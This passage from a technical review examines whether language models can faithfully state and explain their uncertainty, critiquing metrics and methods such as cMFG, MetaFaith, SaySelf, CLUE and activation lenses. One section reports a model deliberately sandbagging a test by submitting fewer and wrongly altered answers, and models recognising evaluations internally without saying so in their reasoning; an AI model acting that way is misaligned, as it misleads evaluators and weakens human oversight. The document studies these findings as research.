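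The bins stop a model from scoring well just because it is usually consistent. Suppose a model's samples agree 95% of the time on nine out of ten questions and 45% of the time on the rest. If it never hedges, its average faithfulness is 0.90, but its cMFG is 0.70 because the two bins count equally. With all ten bins filled, a model that never hedges has a cMFG of about 0.5.

Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, whether it always sounds certain or hedges at random. This is true only of the model that always sounds certain. A model that called every answer "possible", at a decisiveness of 0.5, would have an average gap of 0.25 across the ten bins and a cMFG of 0.75. Hedges chosen at random would give about 0.67. A model can therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by sounding less sure about everything, even if it cannot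 tell its uncertain answers from its confident ones.

### Prompting for doubt

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured cMFG for 16 models on ten datasets ranging from trivia to maths. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54, and the models often used no hedges. The researchers then tried four ways of asking for uncertainty, but even the best one for each dataset only raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, added at most 0.08 on average.

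Their own method is a set of system prompts that describe the model as good at judging its own certainty and include examples of hedging language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts, ten each per strategy, so that the results would not depend on one choice of words. These are the scores on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things:

| Model | Simple request for uncertainty | Hedging language only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
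|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

More than half of the gain came from the hedging language alone. No model scored above the 0.75 it could get by calling everything "possible". The models may well do something better than that, but we can't tell from cMFG alone. A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be a better test. Liu and colleagues report such correlations for the simpler prompts, and they were weak (between −0.22 and 0.23) for 14 of the 16 models.

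The measurement of confidence also has a weakness. The researchers generated the 20 comparison answers with beam search, which returns the texts with the highest overall probability. Each text counts once, however probable it is, so the share of them that supports an answer can differ from the share among random samples.

Annotators preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time, counting only clear wins. But the prompts don't ask for alternatives or a missing fact, so the reader learns only the degree of doubt.

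### Matching hedges to samples

In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers hedged to reflect its degree of doubt. They drew ten answers from the model for each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it and added the matching hedge from their conversion table. They trained the model on all ten hedged answers to each question.

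In the Canberra example, each of the seven correct answers agrees with six of the other nine, which gives a confidence of 0.67, so the training text becomes "It is likely that Canberra is the capital". Each Sydney answer agrees with two of the other nine, which gives 0.22, so its text becomes "It is unlikely that Sydney is the capital". Because the training data still contains seven Canberra answers and three Sydney answers, training should leave the model's answer distribution mostly unchanged.

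Unlike SaySelf, this method needs no answer key, so it keeps the questions on which every sampled answer is wrong. The model also learns how to word wrong answers.

| Model | Simple request for uncertainty | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These are cMFG scores on PopQA for the version that works the hedge into the sentence. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence at the end ("It is likely.") worked less well. The 13B model kept nearly all its gain on Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three datasets. Generating the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning about 2.5 hours on one GPU, so the method needs little compute.

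Tülu's score is still below 0.75, and the two OLMo scores are only slightly above that. But the 13B model's wording clearly varies with the question. For example, it answers that Woody Allen is "very likely" to have directed *Anything Else* and that Bryan Elsley is "unlikely" to have directed *Two of Us*.

The second answer is odd to give a user because it warns against relying on the name without offering another name or a reason for the doubt. The user would have to look up the director from scratch.

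### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Several of the MetaFaith researchers later moved from prompting to reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. Metacognition here means a model's ability to judge its own performance.

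During training, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. The method estimates the model's real confidence from how much these responses agree, so it needs no separate round of sampling. The reward combines faithfulness, correctness, calibration and formatting. The training algorithm reinforces each response in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group average.

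The new step is a second judgment by the model. After each response, the researchers ask the model to predict what share of its sentence scores are faithful, and compare the prediction with the measured share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − measured share)²

If a response is more faithful than the group average, the faithfulness part of its advantage is multiplied by 1 + Z. Suppose three of its four sentence scores are close enough to the samples, a share of 0.75. If the model predicted a share of 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicted 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so accurate self-assessment doesn't help them.

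In a separate stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the scored sentences with hedges. The researchers kept this step out of the reinforcement learning because such training tends to make a model repeat a few phrases, and cMFG does not penalise repetition.

They trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. The scores use a revised version of cMFG, designed for models whose confidence covers only a narrow range:

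| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the multiplier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with the multiplier | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

These results are the best evidence so far that training can make a single-pass statement of doubt faithful. They hardly varied between datasets, although training used only one. On PopQA, the stated confidence tracked the agreement among samples whether agreement was high or low, while the model tuned on hedged answers did poorly when agreement was low. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen, as expected, since correctness was part of the reward.

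The contribution of the self-assessment is less clear. The paper's largest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning, up to 63%, comes from Qwen, where ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than no training. That may just be because its settings were unsuitable for Qwen, since ordinary reinforcement learning worked well on Llama, where the multiplier added only 0.07. Liu and colleagues also report that the models got better at assessing themselves during training, but they caution that this is narrower than general metacognition.

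The comparison with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning should also be treated with some caution. In this study the tuning reduced Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 38%, a much bigger loss than Eikema's group found on its own models and datasets. The ten datasets include long maths problems, but the tuning data contained only short factual answers.

A user of the trained model still learns only how much to doubt each sentence, and not what the alternatives are.

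### Frontier models

The same study also tested three large commercial models, using MetaFaith prompts to improve their faithfulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. On PopQA, GPT-5 got 0.50, about the score of a model that never hedges. The small trained models were far more faithful but far less accurate than the large ones, which answered 69% to 78% of questions correctly.

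Newer models have since replaced all three, and the results may not carry over to them. None of these groups fine-tuned a frontier model to explain its uncertainty, and outsiders could not repeat the reinforcement learning without access to the model's weights. The models Kirchhof's group tested with SelfReflect were all open-weight, and apart from Llama 4 Scout, the largest had around 70 billion parameters. There is therefore limited evidence on whether a frontier model can name its own alternatives in a single pass.

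### Why options are harder than degree

The degree of doubt is one number, and a model can often estimate it without knowing what its other answers would be. For example, it may have learned that the directors of little-known films are hard to remember, and so state low confidence whenever someone asks who directed one.

That shortcut does not work for options. To write "probably the A65, but possibly the A59", the model has to come up with the second road, and it has to be the road that would have appeared in its samples. A pattern such as "I'm often unsure about roads" doesn't contain that information. This would explain why supervised fine-tuning taught a model to hedge at the right level on new questions, while similar fine-tuning on summaries improved the options only on questions the model had already seen.

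The choice of training signal can limit what a model learns to explain about its uncertainty. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (March 2026) trains on entropy across samples, which is zero when all samples agree and grows as they spread out. A 70–30 split between Canberra and Sydney has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and so does a 70–30 split between Canberra and Melbourne. A model trained on this number alone can learn how much to doubt its answer, but not which other city appeared in its samples.

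*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (March 2026) targets the alternatives more directly by training a model to state several answers with probabilities. This format has room for everything a good summary of an answer distribution needs, but whether the summary is faithful depends on where the probabilities come from. A reward for listing correct answers would teach the model to give good alternatives, which may differ from the answers it would give if sampled repeatedly. A user might prefer such a list, but it would be evidence of calibration, not self-knowledge. On a question with several steps, even a faithful list would not identify the fact the model is missing.

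SaySelf remains the most direct attempt to train all three parts, since its explanations can give the degree of uncertainty, the options and the missing fact together. But only its supervised stage trains the explanation, and supervised training led to memorisation in the SelfReflect experiment.

### An experiment that would settle it

The best test would train one open-weight model on questions that need several facts, keeping sampled answers whether or not they are right. A second model would describe where the samples disagree, as GPT-4 did for SaySelf, but without knowing the correct answer. The training set would range from 10,000 to 90,000 questions, because the model should improve on new questions as the data grows if it is learning a general skill rather than memorising.

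The experiment needs a second copy of the model, trained on the same questions but with explanations written from a different model's samples. SaySelf and SelfReflect both lack this comparison. The second copy would learn the same style, hedging habits and common confusions. If the copy trained on its own samples is no better than the second copy at predicting its own answers, the training has taught it what language models in general get wrong and nothing specific to itself.

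A third copy would then undergo reinforcement learning with the SelfReflect score as the reward. Reinforcement learning on a faithfulness measure worked for the degree of doubt, so this is the obvious next step. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a rough version of their metric that runs in under a minute and could serve as a reward signal. The researchers would have to penalise length, or the model would learn to list everything.

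The researchers should score each trained copy's explanations against fresh samples from that copy, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers. They should keep the reasoning in those samples. The Howard Centre samples would then mention Letchworth or Welwyn Garden City, and an explanation that names the towns would get credit for predicting them. The researchers should also report results separately for questions with consistent answers and questions with varied answers, since a general habit of hedging would lower scores on the first group and raise them on the second.

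The model's plain answer gives the lower benchmark, and sample and summarise gives the upper one. If the copy trained on its own samples closes most of the gap between them on new questions, and beats the copy trained on another model's samples, then Xu and colleagues are right that a model can learn to say what it does not know without sampling at answer time. If that copy stays near the plain answer even with 90,000 questions and a reward for faithfulness, the case for sampling at answer time becomes much stronger. At 20 samples per question, the largest training set would take 1.8 million samples, a fifth of the number SaySelf used.

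## Is the stated gap the real cause of the uncertainty?

An explanation can list the right alternatives but give the wrong reason for them. Suppose a model answers the Howard Centre question 100 times and gives 1903 in 60 samples and 1920 in the other 40. Either "I'm not sure which town the centre is in" or "I'm not sure when Letchworth was founded" could explain the two years. If the samples contain only years and both explanations mention the same two, the SelfReflect metric can hardly distinguish the explanations, even though a reader would look up different things depending on which one they were given.

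Researchers can test whether the stated gap causes the uncertainty by giving the model the fact named in its explanation and sampling again. If the doubt is about the location, telling the model where the centre is should make nearly all the answers agree on one year. Telling it when each town was founded should change little, because the samples already agree on those dates.

Entropy is a convenient measure of the doubt:

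U = −Σ P(answer) × log₂ P(answer)

A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Any text added to a prompt can change the answers, though, so the drop only counts if it is larger than the drop from some other text. The useful quantity is

effect = U(question + control text) − U(question + named fact)

where the control text is a passage of similar length on the same topic. In the example, the founding years would make a good control. If the entropy is 0.95 with the founding years and 0.10 with the location, the effect is 0.85 bits.

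The named fact also must not contain the answer, since "the answer is 1920" would remove the doubt whatever had caused it. That makes the test nearly useless for one-step questions such as the capital of Australia, where the missing fact is the answer. For questions with several steps, the test also works with a false fact. If the explanation is right, telling the model that the Howard Centre is in Letchworth should move all its answers to 1903. Those answers would be wrong, but they would show that the explanation had correctly identified what they depend on.

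### Diagnosing the cause from ten answers

Nan and colleagues, who asked the question about the flashlight, came closest to running this test. They drew ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had an entropy above 0.89 bits. A 7–3 split, as in the Canberra example, has an entropy of 0.88 bits and falls just below this threshold, while a 6–4 split exceeds it.

A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, then receives the question and all ten answers. The prompt attributes the answers to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggests that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. The second model classifies the cause of the variation as an unclear question, Tom's lack of knowledge, or both. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" is unclear because Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden that July. If the diagnosis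 includes a lack of knowledge, another prompt asks for the one precise concept that would resolve the disagreement.

No reference labels exist for the causes of a model's uncertainty. Nan and colleagues considered having an LLM judge or human annotators check the diagnoses, but thought both too subjective. Instead, they changed the questions and measured the effect on entropy.

### Clarifying the question

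If a question is ambiguous, rewording it to remove the ambiguity should reduce the doubt, whereas a model that lacks knowledge should stay unsure. The researchers tested this with 2,002 questions from AmbigQA, a set of web questions that can have several valid answers, and 500 from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They prompted a model to clarify each high-entropy question and then drew ten new answers. The table shows how much the entropy fell for each diagnosis:

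| Model and dataset | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, AmbigQA | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AmbigQA | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama3-8B, OpenBookQA | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenBookQA | 28% | 24% | 24% |

In all four rows, clarification helped most when the diagnosis was ambiguity. The order was the same when Llama3-8B diagnosed its own answers, with drops of 28%, 23% and 21% on AmbigQA. So a small model can get some information about the cause from its own samples, without help from a stronger model.

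The differences are modest, however. Entropy also fell by a quarter to a half on the questions with a knowledge gap, where clarification should have had little effect. This may be partly because the rewording instructions let the model add explanations based on real-world facts, which could fill a gap in its knowledge.

Another part of the drop probably comes from how the researchers selected the questions. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. In ten samples, it has about a 12% chance of splitting 6–4 or more evenly, which would pass the cut-off. Samples that pass would average 0.98 bits of entropy. Ten fresh answers to the same unchanged question would average 0.64 bits, about a third less. The effect is largest for questions near the cut-off, and the OpenBookQA questions averaged only 1.06 to 1.35 bits before clarification.

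Since this affects all three diagnoses, the differences between them are better evidence than the size of any one drop. Entropy fell by 4 to 15 percentage points more on the ambiguous questions than on the knowledge-gap questions, which suggests that the diagnoses are informative but often wrong.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

The second experiment is closer to the causal test. It uses physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, an expert-level test with ten options per question. For each high-entropy question, o1-mini named the missing concept. The researchers searched the web for that phrase, added a short passage from the results before the question, and sampled ten new answers.

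| Model | Physics: entropy | Physics: accuracy | Chemistry: entropy | Chemistry: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1.83 → 1.59 | 28% → 35% | 1.90 → 1.64 | 31% → 36% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.81 → 1.65 | 39% → 43% | 1.88 → 1.63 | 42% → 50% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 0.94 | 30% → 72% | 1.77 → 0.71 | 37% → 74% |
| o1-mini | 1.39 → 1.05 | 50% → 71% | 1.58 → 1.33 | 52% → 57% |

Entropy fell and accuracy rose in every case, but the number of questions seems to have been small. The chemistry accuracies for o1-mini match 12 and then 13 right answers out of 23, so the whole gain may be a single question. GPT-4o's match 10 and then 20 out of 27, a gain too large to put down to chance.

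The method worked well on a chemistry question about which of four molecules have a bonding pattern called sp² hybridisation around the central atom. The model's first ten answers were spread over four options, with an entropy of 1.85 bits, and only three were right. The diagnosis was that the model did not know how to work out hybridisation from a molecule's shape and its groups of electrons. The added passage gave the general counting rule without mentioning any of the four molecules, so the model still had to apply the rule to each one. Eight of the next ten answers were right, and the entropy fell to 0.72 bits.

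### Does the added text give the answer away?

The flashlight question is harder to interpret. The diagnosis is plausible, but the named fact, that a battery stores chemical energy, rules out one of the target model's two answers and so nearly reveals which is correct. The second model receives the question and all ten answers before it names the fact, and it may be able to answer correctly itself. It could therefore name a fact that settles the question whether or not the target model lacks that fact.

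The web search could also reveal answers. MMLU-Pro is public, so a passage about a concept might include a similar problem with its solution. The search query contained only the concept's name, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An additional experiment gives a partial check. Instead of searching the web, the researchers had o1-mini write the passage from the name of the concept alone, without the question. For Llama3-8B this made little difference. For GPT-4o, most of the improvement disappeared:

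| GPT-4o | Entropy reduction | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, web passage | 47% | 43 points |
| Physics, written passage | 34% | 14 points |
| Chemistry, web passage | 60% | 37 points |
| Chemistry, written passage | 5% | 0.4 points |

If GPT-4o's doubt in chemistry came from not knowing the named concepts, a competent explanation of them should have helped. The web passages may have been more detailed or accurate, or they may have contained something closer to the answers. Llama3-8B's small gains count against the second possibility, since a model given the answer should improve by more than five or six points. But a small model may fail to use a long passage, as Nan and colleagues point out. GPT-4o may also have known the textbook definitions already, in which case it lacked something else.

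On law questions from MMLU-Pro, the written passages reduced entropy by 38% to 50%, but accuracy rose by only four or five points. (Nan and colleagues report a 58% reduction for GPT-4o, but a fall from 1.41 to 0.82 bits is 42%.) A passage can evidently make a model's answers much more consistent without making them much more accurate. That could happen because the passage fills a real gap with misleading information, or because any passage on the topic steers the answers towards one option.

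The experiments compare each question with its own earlier result, not with the same question plus an irrelevant passage, so they cannot show how much of the improvement depends on naming the right concept. A stronger version would use two controls: a passage about a different concept from the same subject, and ten new answers to the unchanged question. It would also test whether the passage contains the answer, by checking whether a model can choose the right option from the passage and the list of options without seeing the question.

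Nan and colleagues checked 40 of the high-uncertainty questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 of them wrong after receiving the passage. In a problem about the acidity of a mixture, the diagnosed gap was "stoichiometric calculations", the arithmetic of how much of each substance reacts. Some of the wrong answers confused amounts with concentrations, others misidentified which substance ran out first, and others had errors in the logarithm.

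Nan and colleagues argue that the diagnosis is still right in such cases and that the model calculates badly. That makes the diagnosis hard to refute, because a drop in entropy would confirm it and the absence of a drop would count as a calculation error. If the model is still uncertain after it receives the knowledge named in the diagnosis, the missing knowledge was not the whole cause. Their three diagnoses do not cover a model that has the facts it needs but cannot use them reliably.

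### Models that blame the question

ConfuseBench, the test set in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), has 650 cases. Of these, 250 lack a necessary document, 250 have an ambiguous question, and 150 are too hard for the model.

The researchers instead create each cause of uncertainty themselves, so they know what it is. If a model fails even with all the relevant documents, they classify the cause as limited ability. If it succeeds with the full set but fails after they remove some, the cause is a missing document. To create ambiguity, they mostly delete details from clear questions, then keep the questions that the model answers correctly only after a clarification.

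A model then has to choose between searching for documents, asking the user, and reasoning step by step. The right choice depends on the cause. The last column shows how often each model chose correctly overall, and the others show how often it did so for each cause:

| Model | Missing document | Ambiguous question | Limited ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 76% | 20% | 49% |
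| Llama-3-70B | 12% | 97% | 2% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 94% | 10% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 85% | 14% | 45% |

Always asking the user would be right 38% of the time, and Llama-3-70B did barely better than that. The best of the six models, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 55%. GPT-4o's overall figure doesn't quite match the roughly 41% implied by its results for the three causes, probably because the figures come from different sets of cases.

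One example question asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the accompanying documents are about London. The model asks whether the user meant London, although the question is clear. Liu and colleagues liken the models' reluctance to choose the third cause to overconfidence.

The test may exaggerate this reluctance, because the models choose what to do next and do not state a cause. Training on conversations could make a model ask the user by default, even if it would give the right reason when asked. The labels are also less reliable for some models than for others, because a question that one model fails for lack of a document may be too hard for a weaker model even with that document.

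Models were better at identifying the cause of their uncertainty when they first wrote a follow-up question. If the follow-up repeats the original question, the likely cause is limited ability. Otherwise, the method tests whether the follow-up has one answer or several by giving the model a made-up answer and asking for a different one. If the follow-up is "Which city are you referring to?" and the made-up answer is "New York", a model can easily offer London, so the user has to clarify. If the follow-up is about an obscure fact, the model tends to repeat the made-up answer, which suggests that it needs a document. The method raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 49% to 61% and Llama-3-70B's from 41% to 55%.

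A model seems to identify the source of its doubt better when it first puts the doubt into words, but even GPT-4o still gets about four in ten cases wrong. SaySelf's training questions are factual, so its training data probably contains few explanations that attribute doubt to poor reasoning. A model trained on that data might well describe an arithmetic error as a missing fact.

### Conflicts in the evidence

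The cause is easier to investigate when it lies in the text given to the model. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method for such cases. A model receives a claim with two or three passages of evidence and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. CLUE then explains the model's uncertainty by pointing to the places where the texts agree or conflict.

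It does this in three steps:

1. Compute the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to the three verdicts. This needs no sampling.
2. Find the pairs of phrases that matter most to the verdict. CLUE uses the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each word draws on each other word, and groups strongly linked words into phrases. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
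3. Put the three most important pairs into the prompt and have the model explain how they affect its certainty. One version also steers the model's attention, by reducing the weight on all other words to a hundredth in 100 of its attention heads.

The result is an explanation based partly on the model's internal workings, whereas GPT-4 wrote SaySelf's training explanations from the answers alone.

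To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and measure how much the entropy changes. They also check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that change the entropy a lot and leave out the ones that don't. The score is the correlation between the two, from −1 to 1, and these are the results for the two datasets:

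| Model | HealthVer: plain prompt | HealthVer: CLUE with steering | DRUID: plain prompt | DRUID: CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.033 | −0.080 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.020 | −0.130 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.021 | −0.120 | 0.098 |

The plain prompt also asked the model to point out conflicting and supporting phrases. The resulting explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than other words, so a model's unaided account of its doubt did not indicate which words affected that doubt. With CLUE, all six correlations were positive and four were statistically significant, but they were very weak. Even the highest, 0.102, means that the size of a word's effect on entropy accounts for about 1% of the variation in whether an explanation mentions it.

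The test may partly explain this result. A random adjective is seldom part of the conflict that causes the uncertainty, so a good explanation would usually not mention it. A more direct test would be to remove one of the two passages that the explanation describes as conflicting and check whether the entropy falls, then remove a passage the explanation doesn't mention and check whether the entropy stays about the same.

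Readers also preferred CLUE's explanations to those from the plain prompt, but that is not evidence of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only conflicts in the evidence, not gaps in the model's own knowledge. With a knowledge gap, there is no phrase in the input to point to, so the cause of the uncertainty is harder to find and check.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

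A more general objection to explanations based on sampled reasoning is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always (A). Models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and gave reasons for that choice without mentioning the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and on some tasks the final answer usually stayed the same.

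Suppose a model is asked when the town with the Howard Centre was founded, and it answers 1903 because that year often appears near the words "garden city" in its training data. Its reasoning might still place the Howard Centre in Letchworth and give 1903 as the year Letchworth was founded. A second model comparing many such chains of thought would conclude that the uncertainty is about the location, but correcting the location might not change the answer.

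Later findings strengthen the objection. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of those to wrong ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) reports internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test, although its written reasoning did not mention this. According to The Decoder, the internal signs appeared in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while written mentions stayed near zero in most of them.

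These cases concern tests of a model's behaviour, not factual doubt, but they show that written reasoning can omit something the model represents internally. Such omissions may become more common. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, comparing chains of thought will give less information about why answers differ.

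This kind of faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a PhD thesis by the CLUE paper's first author, describes two ways to measure it. Contextual measures change the input or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as expected. Parametric measures remove from the model the knowledge that the reasoning mentions, then check the answer.

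Sun and co-workers trained three models to score well on one measure at a time and tested them on six. Improvement on one contextual measure usually did not carry over to the others, while training on parametric measures brought more consistent gains. They conclude that the measures do not capture the same thing and that relying on a single one can be misleading. This caution also applies to CLUE's test, which is a contextual measure.

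Xu and colleagues concede the objection about chains of thought but point to better calibration, which doesn't show what caused the uncertainty. "I'm not sure which town the centre is in" and "I'm not sure when Letchworth was founded" would both justify lowering the confidence score from 90% to 60%. If 60% is the right number, calibration improves equally with either explanation, although at most one of them correctly identifies the source of the doubt.

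SaySelf has a better defence, which is that its explanations make claims about the model's behaviour that researchers can test without trusting the chains of thought they came from. If telling the model the location makes the years agree, and telling it the founding dates doesn't, then the answers depend on the location, even if the written reasoning was inaccurate. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the explanations but did not give the model the missing facts they named and sample new answers, although this would be fairly easy to add to their tests.

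### Reading the cause from activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, might contain evidence about the cause of its uncertainty that its explanation omits. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) looks in the activations for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information or knowledge), conflicting evidence, and general uncertainty.

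One method uses the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to produce. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, researchers collect words that express it and words that express the matching kind of certainty. The lens maps each word to a direction in the model's activations. Subtracting the average certainty direction from the average uncertainty direction gives one direction for each kind. Projecting each token's activations onto these four directions shows which kind of uncertainty is most prominent at that point. The method needs only one response and no training or answer key.

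In one example, Qwen3.5 answers a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia. The most prominent reading is incompleteness while the model writes that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet used, then conflicting evidence as it weighs Hamlet's love against his cruelty. At the final word, "her", the most prominent reading is general uncertainty, and this last result is hard to interpret. The four readings are shares of a total, so one kind of uncertainty can look prominent even where the model is hardly uncertain.

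Braun and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the directions are meaningful. First, a confidence score based partly on them separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.71 across three models and four benchmarks, compared with 0.68 for a measure of how much ten sampled answers varied in meaning. Second, adding one of the four directions to a model's activations while it processed a prompt could make it hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions influence how much doubt a model expresses.

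Neither result shows that the reading identifies the right cause for a given question. The AUROC measures how well the reading predicts wrong answers, not whether it explains them, and adding doubt artificially doesn't show where doubt normally comes from. ConfuseBench could test this, because the cause in each case is known. If the readings identify the right cause, removing a document should raise the incompleteness reading and restoring it should lower that reading, while the ambiguity reading should hardly change.

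Even then, the reader would learn only the type of problem, because "incompleteness" could mean doubt about the town or doubt about the year. Better lenses might get closer to the specific fact. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the J-lens's errors to positions in the text that add noise to its estimates. Their improved version, which mostly discards those positions, more reliably reveals the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning. The town is one such fact in the Howard Centre question. If both Letchworth and Welwyn Garden City showed up in the activations before the model wrote a year, that would support an explanation that names the location as the source of doubt.

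Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the unspoken signs of recognising a test with natural language autoencoders, which produce a full description instead of single words. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and another copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction matches the original, so the text has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. SelfReflect is similar because it scores a summary by how well it predicts the model's next answer.

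The reward does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful or even readable, and the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods. A description that mentions doubt about the Howard Centre's location would also need an independent check. The simplest is probably to tell the model the location and sample again.

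## Does the text improve calibration beyond the score?

An explanation can give the wrong reason for a model's uncertainty and still improve the model's confidence score. A model that has to write down what might be wrong with its answer may give a lower, more accurate score, even if it identifies the wrong problem. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they defend SaySelf, so it matters whether the score really improves and whether the text causes the improvement.

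Researchers can test whether the text improves calibration by removing it and measuring the score again. The few groups that have done so mostly found that the text helps. Training the score on right and wrong answers accounts for most of the drop in ECE, while the text may matter more for separating right answers from wrong ones. None of the experiments shows whether a model needs a real explanation or would do as well with any text of the same length.

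### SaySelf without its explanations

Xu and colleagues trained a second version of Mistral-7B on answers and confidence scores alone, leaving the explanations out of the supervised stage. The results are averages over three runs:

| Test set | ECE with explanations | ECE without | AUROC with explanations | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.356 | 0.375 | 0.716 | 0.493 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.337 | 0.361 | 0.611 | 0.495 |
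| StrategyQA | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.607 | 0.457 |
| FEVER | 0.370 | 0.385 | 0.648 | 0.483 |
| HaluEval | 0.266 | 0.429 | 0.732 | 0.489 |
| ParaRel | 0.327 | 0.473 | 0.682 | 0.485 |

On four of the sets, the full method and the model without explanations differ in ECE by at most 0.02. The gaps on HaluEval (0.16) and ParaRel (0.15) are much larger, but the model without explanations was also less accurate there, at 77% against 84% on HaluEval and 57% against 63% on ParaRel. Each percentage point of accuracy that an overconfident model loses adds 0.01 to its ECE if its stated confidence stays the same. Lower accuracy could therefore explain nearly half of each gap.

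The drop in accuracy is odd, because SaySelf's model writes its answer before the explanation and so can't use the explanation to find the answer. Learning to write about rival facts may have improved the model's knowledge, or the two training runs may have differed in some other way.

### The formula and the figures

The ECE column is hard to interpret because the formula Xu and colleagues print, the mean absolute difference between confidence and outcome, can make both exaggerated and overly low confidence look like better calibration. SaySelf got 35.9% of HotpotQA right, so stating 0% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.359, almost the same as its reported 0.356.

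The documentation that Xu and colleagues published with their code names the script that produced the tables but not the formula it uses. The figures themselves suggest that it was not the printed one. An AUROC near 0.5 usually means that confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. In that case, the printed formula gives on average

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m

where p is the share of right answers and m is the average confidence. The result always lies between p and 1 − p. On TruthfulQA, the model without explanations was right 49.6% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.495, so it should have scored about 0.50 whatever confidence it stated. The reported figure is 0.361. On FEVER, the formula should give at least 0.48, and the reported figure is 0.385.

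Ordinary ECE can easily produce such values. A model that is right half the time and always states 86% has an ECE of 0.36. Xu and colleagues' values are also close to those in the outside replication by Li and colleagues, who used ordinary ten-bin ECE. Li and colleagues measured 0.48 before training and 0.34 with SaySelf for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, and Xu and colleagues report 0.47 and 0.33 for the closely related Llama 3 8B.

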